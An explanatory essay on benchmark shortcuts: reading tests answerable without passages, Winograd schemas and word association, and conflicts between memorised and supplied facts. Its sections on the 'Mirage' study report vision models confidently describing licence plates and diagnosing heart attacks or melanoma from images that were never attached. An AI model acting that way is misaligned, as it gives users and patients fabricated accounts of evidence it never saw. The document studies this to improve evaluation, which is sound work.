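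Multiple-choice questions tend to contain more clues to their answers. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained models without passages on three datasets with four options per question. RACE++ comes from English exams for Chinese students, COSMOSQA covers everyday situations, and ReClor tests logical reasoning at graduate level. They also tested each model on the datasets it hadn't trained on, which helps separate general knowledge from the habits of one dataset's question writers.

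| Test set | Trained on same dataset: question and options | Trained on same dataset: options only | Trained on RACE++: question and options | Trained on RACE++: options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 57% | 42% | (same) | (same) |
| COSMOSQA | 69% | 57% | 54% | 21% |
| ReClor | 52% | 49% | 35% | 34% |

A model trained on RACE++ could not have learned the patterns in COSMOSQA's options, and it scored below chance when it saw only those options. When it also saw the questions, it scored 54%, so it was probably using general knowledge of how people behave. On ReClor, seeing the question made almost no difference, and most of the advantage over chance disappeared when the model was trained on a different dataset, so the advantage seems to come from a regularity in ReClor's options. Some of the drop may have another cause, though, because the RACE++ model also did much worse on ReClor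 when it had the passages.

People can use some of the same cues. Without the passages, three graduate students correctly answered 92% of the 100 RACE++ questions on which the model was most certain and 32% of the 100 on which it was least certain. One of the easy questions asks whom the Make-A-Wish charity helps, and the options include sick children and "serious officers". Another asks what "seasick" means, which is a good vocabulary question for students learning English even though it tests nothing about the passage.

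*Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2023) tested similar models on Cambridge English exams at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced).

| Level | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 90% | 50% |
| B2 | 73% | 49% |
| C1 | 57% | 51% |
| C2 | 64% | 49% |

They take the steady scores without the passage as evidence that the harder exams are harder because they demand more comprehension. That seems right, although the top two levels had only 111 questions in total. The passages raised the model's accuracy by 40 percentage points at B1 but by less than 6 at C1, where it evidently struggled to understand them. A high score without the passage can therefore be about half of a model's score with the passage or nearly all of it, depending on how well the model reads.

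Older reading benchmarks are now even easier to answer without their passages. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions from RACE, the predecessor of RACE++. The models got between 47% and 67% right without the passages and between 87% and 96% with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest in both conditions. In a separate check of three models without the passages, at least two models answered correctly on 64% of RACE questions and on 50% of questions from QuALITY, a test based on long articles. If the models had guessed at random, at least two would have been right on about 16% of questions.

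Some newer benchmarks avoid the problem by using unfamiliar material. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote contexts containing new or obscure knowledge, and GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks without the contexts. *MGAL* (2026) reports that a model's score fell from 73% to 31% when the long documents were removed. The model could still supply well-known facts without them, such as the 2030 date for international malaria targets.

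How well a model answers without the passage depends on the question format as well as the material. *EpiQAL* (2026) is a set of epidemiology questions in three parts. Without the documents, one model's score fell from 90% to 4% on the first part but only from 64% to 35% on the second, where the answer options carry some information.

### Vision models without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the same check to models that take images as well as text. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, on six benchmarks. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They sent the same prompts with and without the images, and did not mention that any were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their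 accuracy without the images.

Most of the prompts required the models to select exactly one option, which left them little room to say that the image was missing. A separate test used 200 open-ended questions that allowed this. One question, for example, asked what licence plate number an image showed, with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave a Texas plate number. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described details of missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

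Mirages could do harm in medicine. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, with a note saying an image was attached when none was. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings. A patient whose photo fails to upload needs to be told so, even if the model's guess is accurate.

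ReXVQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the questions and answers, without the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, it outscored all the frontier models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model they started from came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers beforehand.

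The small model can't read X-rays at all, so a score above the radiologists' on this test isn't by itself evidence of that ability. The score also doesn't show that the model would be useful in a hospital, since it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably weren't. We can't tell from this result whether the frontier models reached their own scores in the same way.

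A broader survey suggests that the problem extends beyond medicine. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which is about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions.

### Correcting the mirage score for guessing

Asadi and colleagues summarise their results with a mirage score:

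mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

This is one minus Tuinman's passage dependence index, with images in place of passages, and it isn't corrected for guessing either. Suppose a model gets 45% right without images and 60% with them, on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 45/60 = 0.75. But it would get 25% without either images or any useful text, so a fairer comparison subtracts this from both figures:

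corrected score = (0.45 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 20/35 = 0.57

The text now accounts for 57% of what the model achieves beyond guessing, instead of 75% of everything.

The correction matters most for yes/no questions, like those the study took from VQA-RAD. A model that gets 70% of them right with the images and 50% by guessing without them has a mirage score of 71%. This may help explain why medical benchmarks were the most susceptible in the study, where scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

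The study gives enough figures to make the correction for three models on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam with five options per question.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

These numbers also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that in every case tested, models' accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. For Gemini-3-Pro, accuracy was 37.9% without images and rose by 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it was 32.1% without images and rose by 36.7 points. The figures come from a later experiment in the same paper, so different runs may explain the conflict, but the claim doesn't seem to hold for every model and benchmark.

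Even after correcting for guessing, the ratio depends on the model as well as the benchmark. On the Cambridge exams, the corrected ratio is 0.39 at B1 and 0.83 at C1, although the model did about equally well without the passages at both levels. A model that read the passages better would have had a lower ratio on the same C1 questions. Reporting accuracy with and without the passages, along with the chance level, is therefore more informative than reporting any single ratio.

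### Subject knowledge, hints and dataset regularities

A model can answer correctly without the image in at least three ways. It may use knowledge of the subject, a hint in the wording of the question, or a learned regularity that holds only in one dataset. Yuan and colleagues distinguish the first two, and the small X-ray model probably relied heavily on the third.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the first two. One item asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted, so a model that knows the capital doesn't need the map. Another asks about the colour of a sidewalk, and the question and options strongly favour grey.

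Not all of these routes are shortcuts under both image reading and diagnostic accuracy, two constructs that are easy to confuse in medicine. Image reading is the ability to work out what an image shows. Diagnostic accuracy is how often someone reaches the right diagnosis using all the evidence a doctor would normally have, including the patient's history.

| Route | Image reading | Diagnostic accuracy |
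|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge applied to the patient's history | Shortcut if it replaces the image | Legitimate |
| Hint in the question's wording | Shortcut | Shortcut, unless a doctor would have the same information |
| Regularity of one dataset | Shortcut | Shortcut |

Suppose a question describes a 68-year-old smoker with a fever and a cough that produces rust-coloured phlegm, shows a chest X-ray, and asks for the diagnosis. A doctor might reasonably suspect pneumonia from this history before looking at the X-ray, but the history also lets a model answer correctly without reading the X-ray.

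Hints in the wording are harder to classify. "Where is the fracture?" implies that there is a fracture. A radiologist sometimes gets similar information from a colleague who has examined the patient and writes "suspected fracture" on the request. But the colleague may be wrong, whereas the person who wrote the exam question knew the answer. A model that learns to treat such hints as always correct would do worse in a hospital than on the exam.

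Patterns specific to one dataset, such as overlong correct options in badly edited exams, don't help with real patients. Asadi and colleagues found that when Gemini-3-Pro answered MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM questions without images, it did better if the prompt named the dataset. The name of an exam isn't medical evidence, so the improvement is hard to justify under either construct. The frequency of each disease in a dataset is a borderline case. Knowing it is useful if the dataset resembles the patients a clinic sees, but not if its creators chose more unusual cases.

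If the model made the final decision by itself, a hospital could reasonably care only about diagnostic accuracy, and not about whether the model used the X-ray. But a doctor who already knows the patient's history usually wants the X-ray to add something. Say the history makes pneumonia 70% likely, and a model that uses the X-ray is five times as likely to report pneumonia when the patient has it as when they don't. Its report of pneumonia raises the odds from 7:3 to 35:3, or about 92%. If the model has only restated what the history suggests, the probability should stay at 70%. A doctor who raises it to 92% anyway has counted the history twice, and might not order another test that the patient needs.

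### Why did accuracy fall when the model had to guess?

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks with an extra instruction. They told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess based on its knowledge and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than without the instruction. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

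The difference between the two conditions is surprising because the model had the same questions and options in both. The researchers suggest that when the model assumes there is an image, it invents a plausible one and draws on patterns it would not otherwise use, whereas when it knows there is no image, it reasons more cautiously from the question. SAT students without the passages did something like inventing the image when they reconstructed the theme of the missing text.

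The instruction may also have lowered the score more directly. A model that has to give a reason based on its knowledge may pass over an answer that only fits the dataset's usual pattern, because that fit is a weak reason. Or the model may put less effort into a question when the instruction allows guessing. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

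Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looked for signs of mirages in models' internal activity and proposed two mechanisms, false internal images and biases in the text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that both are still hypotheses. The difference matters for the constructs above because a model that imagines the typical X-ray for a patient with a certain history is using medical knowledge indirectly, while one that recognises the style of a dataset is not using that knowledge.

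A model's score without images depends on its instructions. Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking models to guess, so they probably miss some. The lower score from asking models to guess may still be closer to what a model can justify from the text, while the higher score may be closer to what it can gain on the benchmark.

### Removing the questions that models can answer anyway

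To remove questions that don't require the image, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without it, which left only 23% to 26% of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Many of the deleted questions may have been sound, because models can guess correctly. If every question required the image and three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions.

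Yuan and colleagues used a rule that is less sensitive to luck. They sampled eight answers from each of five models and removed an item if the average accuracy was above 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the items. They then removed items that almost every model could answer with the image, and items with faults such as wrong answer keys. Average scores fell by 20.3 points overall, by 32.6 points for expert knowledge and by only 8.6 points for visual logic. The fall for expert knowledge is partly what we would expect if models had been relying on knowledge instead of the images, but the second filter would also have lowered the scores of models that used the images.

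The remaining questions can show whether a model can use images when the text isn't enough. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the three models in the *Mirage* study still got 67% to 73% right with the images, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did as well as on the full benchmark. They were clearly using the images there, even though they could answer many of the other questions without them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they got only 15% to 23% right, about what they would get by guessing among five options. The images may have been too hard for them, or the models may have kept following misleading hints in the text.

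A filtered benchmark therefore measures something narrower than the original. It contains the cases in which the text doesn't suggest the right answer, sometimes including cases in which it suggests the wrong one. These cases may be a good test of image reading, but they're a poor sample of patients, because a patient's history is usually consistent with the X-ray.

Suppose the patient's history suggests the right diagnosis in 60 of 100 cases. One model ignores the history and gets 75% right, both in those 60 cases and in the other 40. A second model uses the image and the history, and gets 95% of the 60 right and 55% of the other 40. The second model scores higher on the full set, 79% to 75%, but lower once the 60 cases are filtered out, 55% to 75%. The filtered ranking is suitable for choosing a model to read images without being swayed by the history, but a model meant to diagnose patients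 like these should be chosen by its score on the full set.

Filtering can narrow a reading test in a similar way. For *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about full-length novels, the researchers dropped any question that at least one of four models could answer without the book. Together with checks for errors and unnatural questions, this cut 11,584 questions to 1,124. The best score on the remaining questions without the books was 11.7%. But the filter probably removed many questions about the main events of famous novels, which a good reader should also be able to answer.

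Test authors can instead keep the typical questions and make outside knowledge useless for answering them. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses a set of speeches with equal numbers of speakers for and against each controversial topic. A model had to say which side a speaker took. Knowing about the topic doesn't reveal the speaker's side, so the model scored exactly 50% without the speech, compared with 65% when given a transcript.

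An X-ray test could do the same by pairing each history with two X-rays, one showing pneumonia and one not. The history would then be useless for choosing between them, which is ideal for a test of image reading. A test of diagnostic accuracy, however, needs histories as informative as those in the clinic. Reporting the score from the histories alone can show how much the images add.

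## Is word association a shortcut or a form of common sense?

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. It pairs sentences in much the same way as the X-rays above are paired. Its best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and the test-taker has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small."

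A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis described councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. People answer such questions almost without thinking. Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense to answer them as well, such as knowing that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container too small. Machines now do nearly as well as people on the original items, and researchers disagree about whether the machines use common sense or have just learned which words go together.

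### What the twin sentences cancel out

The contestant sees only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. Suppose a program adds up its evidence that "it" means the trophy. Let A be the evidence from everything the two sentences share, such as the order of the nouns, and let B(w) be the evidence from the special word w, which is "large" or "small". The program chooses the trophy if

A + B(w) > 0

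If the program ignores the special word, B(w) is zero and it gives the same answer to both sentences, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Its expected score is 50% whatever A is, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" does no better than guessing. To get both sentences right, the program needs A + B(large) to be positive and A + B(small) to be negative, so it must use the special word.

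A program can sometimes answer a Winograd schema correctly without thinking about the situation. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", it could pick the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. Pairing the sentence with a twin that changes the special word and flips the answer can't cancel this cue, because the cue depends on that word. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that Levesque therefore banned such items separately. He also banned items that a reader can answer from the kinds of thing a word applies to, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant.

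### Which corpus, and how simple?

The racecar item is easy to fix by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck, but it's much harder to say in general which items the ban covers. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's three original authors, describe the banned cue as simple co-occurrence frequency. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012), the original paper, was stricter and called for items whose answers are hard to find with "statistical techniques over text corpora". A language model is a statistical technique trained on a text corpus, so on this wording, an item that a language model can easily answer was never a proper Winograd schema. On Kocijan and colleagues' narrower wording, the item could be good and the model's success could count.

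The authors called a suitable item "Google-proof" and at first meant this almost literally. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, their online list, mentions using Google's count of result pages to check doubtful items. But Google can give different people different results, and its index keeps changing. A later version of the collection cites a 2015 note by Davis about a 70,000-fold difference between Google's hit counts and the number of results it returned.

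Even with better counts, researchers would still have to decide how simple the association has to be. In one item, Joe has sold his house and bought another, and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. No single word reveals the answer, but Kocijan and colleagues found 481,000 Google results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

If phrases count as associations, perhaps whole sentences should too. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate the consequence with a tiny training set for classifying reviews as positive or negative. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "not good" and "very bad" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but every two-word phrase does. Removing the phrase-level patterns too would leave nothing to learn from.

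A ban on associations of any length would similarly rule out the regularities from which people learn what "too large" means. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) calls the ban on statistical association "the least achievable constraint".

### The 37 associative items

The first language models to do clearly better than chance made the problem practical. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked which version made the following words more probable. For the trophy item, with "big" as the special word, they compared

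P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because **the trophy**)

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because **the suitcase**)

A combination of 14 models got 63.7% of the 273 standard items right, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, then asked how many of the items were free of word association. They showed three annotators only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun, such as "get it repaired" with a tree and a roof. They counted an item as associative if all three annotators saw a strong link between the clause and one candidate but not the other, and found 37 such items. The annotators' agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

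| System | Associative items (37) | Other items (236) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 language models combined | 91.9% | 56.8% | 61.5% |
| 14 language models combined | 83.8% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-2, larger version tested | 91.9% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Search-engine system | 50.0% | 58.3% | 57.1% |

The paper's appendix gives 252 non-associative items instead of 236, but with the 37 associative items that would make 289, more than the 273 in the whole set. GPT-2's scores fit 236, since its percentages correspond to 34 of 37 and 155 of 236 correct, or 189 of 273 (69.2%) overall. The 236 presumably include most or all of the 42 items on which the annotators disagreed, so some may contain weaker associations.

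The search-engine system looked for evidence about the events in a sentence but ignored the candidates' identities, so it couldn't use a link between "roof" and "repaired". It did no better than chance on the associative items.

Associative items were clearly easier for the language models, but they don't explain all of the models' success. The 14 combined models got 31 of the associative items and 143 of the others right, compared with 18.5 and 118 expected from guessing. About two thirds of their advantage over guessing came from the other items.

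But some of that advantage seems to have come from the names themselves. Trichelair and colleagues swapped the two candidates in the 131 items where the sentence still made sense afterwards, for example by having Janie keep the ball from Emma instead of Emma keeping it from Janie. The correct answer should swap too, but the 14 models changed their answer only 44% of the time, and their accuracy on these items fell from 63.4% to 53.4%.

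### Measuring association directly

Annotators' impressions are one way to identify associations, and word counts are another. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(c, w) = log [ p(c, w) / (p(c) × p(w)) ]

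Here c is a word from one of the candidates and w is a word from the part that differs between the twins. If "racecar" and "fast" occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is positive. If "school bus" and "fast" occur together only as often as they would by chance, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. A program that always chooses the candidate with the higher average PMI would pick the racecar.

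This program got 54.4% of 285 items right, while BERT, a language model from 2018, got 61.8% and people got 97.9%. The program did almost as well as the language models on the items that Trichelair's annotators had called associative, and it was at chance on the rest. This supports the annotators' labels. It also shows that the models were using more than associations between single words, although they could still have been using associations that involve several words.

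BERT often relied very little on the special word. In one pair, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly because "she" always has good luck in one version, and because "she" always wears a red turban in the other. BERT strongly preferred Alice in both. When Abdou and colleagues compared the items BERT got right by the widest margins with those it got wrong by the widest margins, 50% to 60% overlapped. In terms of the formula above, A was so large that B(w) made no difference.

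Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving a mark only if the model gets both twins right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. They tested a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had extra training on similar sentences, and it got 89.7% of single items and 79.4% of pairs right. A model that got each sentence right independently with a probability of 0.897 would get both right 80.5% of the time, so the ten-point drop need not be a sign of hidden shortcuts.

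The model answered 244 of 272 sentences correctly and got both sentences right in 108 of 136 pairs, so each of its 28 wrong answers fell in a different pair. In each of those pairs, it must have chosen the same candidate twice, as BERT did with Alice. In the other 108, it changed its answer correctly when the special word changed.

Removing the associative items hardly changed these results. The model got 89.5% of the remaining single items and 79.1% of the remaining pairs right, so its success didn't depend mainly on the 37 items that people could identify as associative. Elazar and colleagues then cut the sentences down to fragments such as "because it is too large", which don't contain enough information for a person to answer. The model still got 64.9% of single items and 33.9% of pairs right. Without the associative items, its score on pairs fell to exactly 25% with these fragments,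 but was 34.4% with another type that removed only the names of the candidates. So the annotators had missed some cues, though these scores are far below the 79% that the model reached on pairs with full sentences.

### How the challenge fell

In the only contest based on the challenge, held in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun questions. In May 2019, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard 273 items. In November, RoBERTa reached 90.1% after being trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems.

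Kocijan and colleagues concluded in their 2022 history that the challenge had met its aims of being easy for people and easy to mark, but not its third aim of adequately testing commonsense reasoning. They thought it had been a mistake to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people seem to. They also quoted a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would attract clever techniques that solved it without any understanding.

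They had expected success to show common sense and changed their minds after a language model succeeded, so they might have judged a system they liked better differently. But they also gave a reason that doesn't depend on how the model works. The facts about size that explain the trophy sentence also help a person load a van or a robot choose a box, but a model trained to resolve pronouns might be able to use them only for pronouns.

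That was a good objection to the systems of 2019. It is weaker against current general-purpose models, which can also give advice on packing a suitcase, and it wouldn't apply to a model that used the facts wherever they were needed.

### Tests since then

Researchers have since tried to make the items harder to answer by association or from memory. For *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the WinoGrande validation items so that the missing noun came at the end of the sentence. All ten models in their main comparison did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest OPT model fell from 69% to 58%. On a sample of 100 items from the original challenge, the same Llama model fell from 88% to 66%.

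Memorisation explains little of the drop in models' scores when WinoGrande sentences are rewritten. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of the 1,267 validation items in one set of training data and none in another, and models trained on either set still did worse on the rewritten sentences. Memorisation is a more serious concern for the original Winograd Schema Challenge. They cite a finding that 58.2% of its items appear in RedPajama, a large collection of training text.

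WinoWhat takes the lower scores to mean that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason. But moving the blank to the end of the sentence also required a change in scoring. WinoWhat scored the original sentences by the probability of the words after the blank, as Trinh and Le had done, and the rewritten ones by the probability of the candidates themselves. Trinh and Le had warned of a similar problem in 2018, that a program that counts the candidate's own probability may reject "trophy" just because it's a rare word. For one of their models, ignoring that probability had corrected 64 of 102 wrong answers. Some of the drop could therefore come from the new scoring, even if the models understood the rewritten sentences equally well.

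The main models in WinoWhat were released between 2022 and 2024 and are now far behind the best, so the result shows little about what current models can do. Gevers and colleagues describe a more direct test of association, the concept-reversed Winograd schema challenge of 2024. Its makers changed the candidates so that the wrong one had the stronger association, and accuracy fell. Unlike a paraphrase, this change targets association, so one would expect accuracy to fall if the models had been relying on it.

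### The case for association as knowledge

Words usually occur together for a reason. "Repaired" occurs with "roof" and not with "tree" because people repair roofs, not trees. Trinh and Le argue that text encodes human knowledge in this way, so a model that learns to predict text picks up some of that knowledge. Associations can also link longer pieces of text. For example, their model judged how likely "is too big" was after a sentence about something that didn't fit in a suitcase. To predict this well across many objects and containers, a model would have to learn something very close to the rule that people use.

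As further evidence of common sense, Trinh and Le report that their models often identified the special word. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, it was one of the two words whose probabilities changed most in favour of the right candidate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only three words, "is too big", follow the pronoun in the trophy sentence, so two words chosen at random would include "big" two thirds of the time. A model that simply associated "racecar" with "fast" would also pick out the special word. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), a reply to Trinh and Le, denies that such data-driven methods are serious models of commonsense reasoning.

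Schwartz and Stanovsky make a better argument for association. One of their examples of common sense is that "a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large", which is nearly the same as the trophy item. If researchers removed every correlation like this from the training data, a model couldn't learn what to assume when a text leaves something out. Texts leave out a great deal because writers rely on readers to fill in what normally happens.

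This argument is about training data, and dropping associative items from a test doesn't remove a model's knowledge that roofs get repaired. But the argument still matters for tests, because if knowing what normally happens is part of common sense, a test that excludes every item answerable from that knowledge alone will underrepresent the construct.

### The case against

Associations reflect what usually happens, but people also use common sense when something unusual happens. In one schema, Alice tries frantically to stop her daughter from chatting at a party, and onlookers wonder why "she" is behaving so strangely. To work out that "she" is Alice, a reader has to realise that chatting at a party is normal and trying to stop it is not. If the daughter is barking instead, "she" is the daughter. "Barking" and "strangely" may well be associated, but that doesn't help with the chatting version.

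Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that a model which relies only on usual associations will make mistakes. For example, a small statue might not fit into a suitcase that is divided into compartments. People make such mistakes too. They may assume that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's biggest city is often its capital. Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer a model to ask for more information or decline to answer, which a two-option test doesn't allow.

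An association can be true of the world but irrelevant to a particular question. WinoBias, a set of schemas about people's jobs, includes a sentence in which a farmer knows an editor because "he" or "she" is really famous. The pronoun refers to the editor either way. According to Kocijan and colleagues, publicly available systems scored up to 21 points higher when the pronoun matched the sex that usually does the job than when it didn't. The systems had presumably learned something true about who does which jobs, and it led them to resolve the pronoun incorrectly. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception to their argument for such cases.

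Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, argued that a good semblance of intelligent behaviour was not enough, and suggested an item that would be hard to answer by association. In the item, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of XYZZY, an invented material described as 98% air. No corpus links XYZZY to tables or balls, so to tell that "it" is the table, the reader has to work out from the description that XYZZY would make a flimsy one. A model could still use an association between "lightweight" and things that break, but it would have to apply that association to a new material.

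### The roof item under three constructs

One of the 37 associative items shows what each side gets right. In this item, a storm knocks a tree through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Suppose a model chooses the roof only because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together.

If the construct is pronoun resolution, word association seems a perfectly good way to answer. A translation program has to determine what "it" refers to before it can choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun in French, and its users don't care whether it pictured the storm. In ordinary text the association will nearly always be right. Dropping the items that association can solve would make the test worse, because ordinary sentences are full of helpful associations. Winograd schemas already have unusually few of them, and Kocijan and colleagues say that such schemas rarely occur in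 books or newspapers. A model's score on them could easily understate how well it would resolve pronouns in ordinary text.

If the construct is possession of commonsense knowledge, the answer is some evidence that the model knows people repair roofs. The evidence is weak, because a model could learn the same association from advertisements for roof repairs without learning that a damaged roof lets in rain or that nobody can repair a fallen tree. A stronger test would ask about the same facts in other ways, such as whom the owner should call about the roof and whom about the tree. If the model can answer those questions too, it hardly matters that it first learned the facts from words that occur together.

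If the construct is reasoning with that knowledge, the association is a shortcut. The reader is supposed to infer that the falling tree has broken the roof and that the owner wants the roof mended and the tree taken away. But the annotators could choose the roof from "get it repaired" and the two candidates alone, without knowing there had been a storm. A correct answer is therefore almost no evidence that the model made the inference. The challenge was meant mainly to test this construct, so there was good reason to exclude the item.

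They could also have kept it and added another pair. Suppose the storm blows the roof off a neighbour's shed and into someone's garden, where it chips a statue. The garden's owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. The statue needs repairing and the roof needs removing, although people more often talk about repairing roofs and removing statues. A model that relied on those associations would get the original pair right and the new pair wrong, scoring two out of four, the same as it would by guessing.

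## When should a model answer from the supplied text, and when from memory?

A model can use a memorized fact, such as that people repair roofs, to interpret a sentence about a storm. But when its memory contradicts the text in the prompt, it has to answer from one or the other. Benchmark designers disagree about which it should use, so the same answer can be scored as correct on one benchmark and wrong on another.

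One item comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. The question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the country declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". A model could answer "Germany" from memory or "Taiwan" from the passage, and four kinds of test would mark those answers differently:

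| Design | Construct | "Germany" | "Taiwan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question answering (no passage shown) | Knowledge from training | Right | Wrong |
| Reading test with altered facts | Reading of the passage | Wrong | Right |
| Grounding test | Keeping to the supplied document | Wrong | Right |
| Test with false retrieved documents | Finding the truth despite misleading text | Right | Wrong |

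The reading test and the grounding test agree here, but they can differ on longer answers. Suppose a model answers, "Taiwan, which was then under Japanese rule." The addition is true but isn't in the passage. A reading test that checks only for the right name would accept this answer, but a grounding test would reject it.

### How the four designs work

Closed-book tests measure parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) consists of 1,000 short factual questions that models answer without any tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, which has 2,104 such questions. It uses only facts found in Wikipedia, which models have probably seen in training, and excludes every question that any of five freely downloadable models could answer. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions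 correctly, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%.

In altered-fact reading tests, the passage must win. Longpre and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and made that name the correct answer. They also calculated a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original fact and p_s the share that give the substitute. One of their models rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and another, trained on news questions, fell back on the original up to 75% of the time. Recent models seem much better at this when the task is clearly about the text, as in Wang and Song's experiment with famous names.

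*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the FACTS Grounding test, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to use nothing else. Other language models judge the responses and count a whole response as inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim. In an example from the judges' instructions, the document states only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so the sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, even if it is true.

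This rule penalizes long answers. If each claim has an independent 97% chance of being supported, a response with 10 claims passes 74% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 40% of the time. On the version of the test that Cheng and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. The two judge models agreed with human raters on only 76% and 72% of a sample of responses. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own knowledge may bias its verdicts. This is a particular problem here because a judge might approve an unsupported claim that matches its own knowledge.

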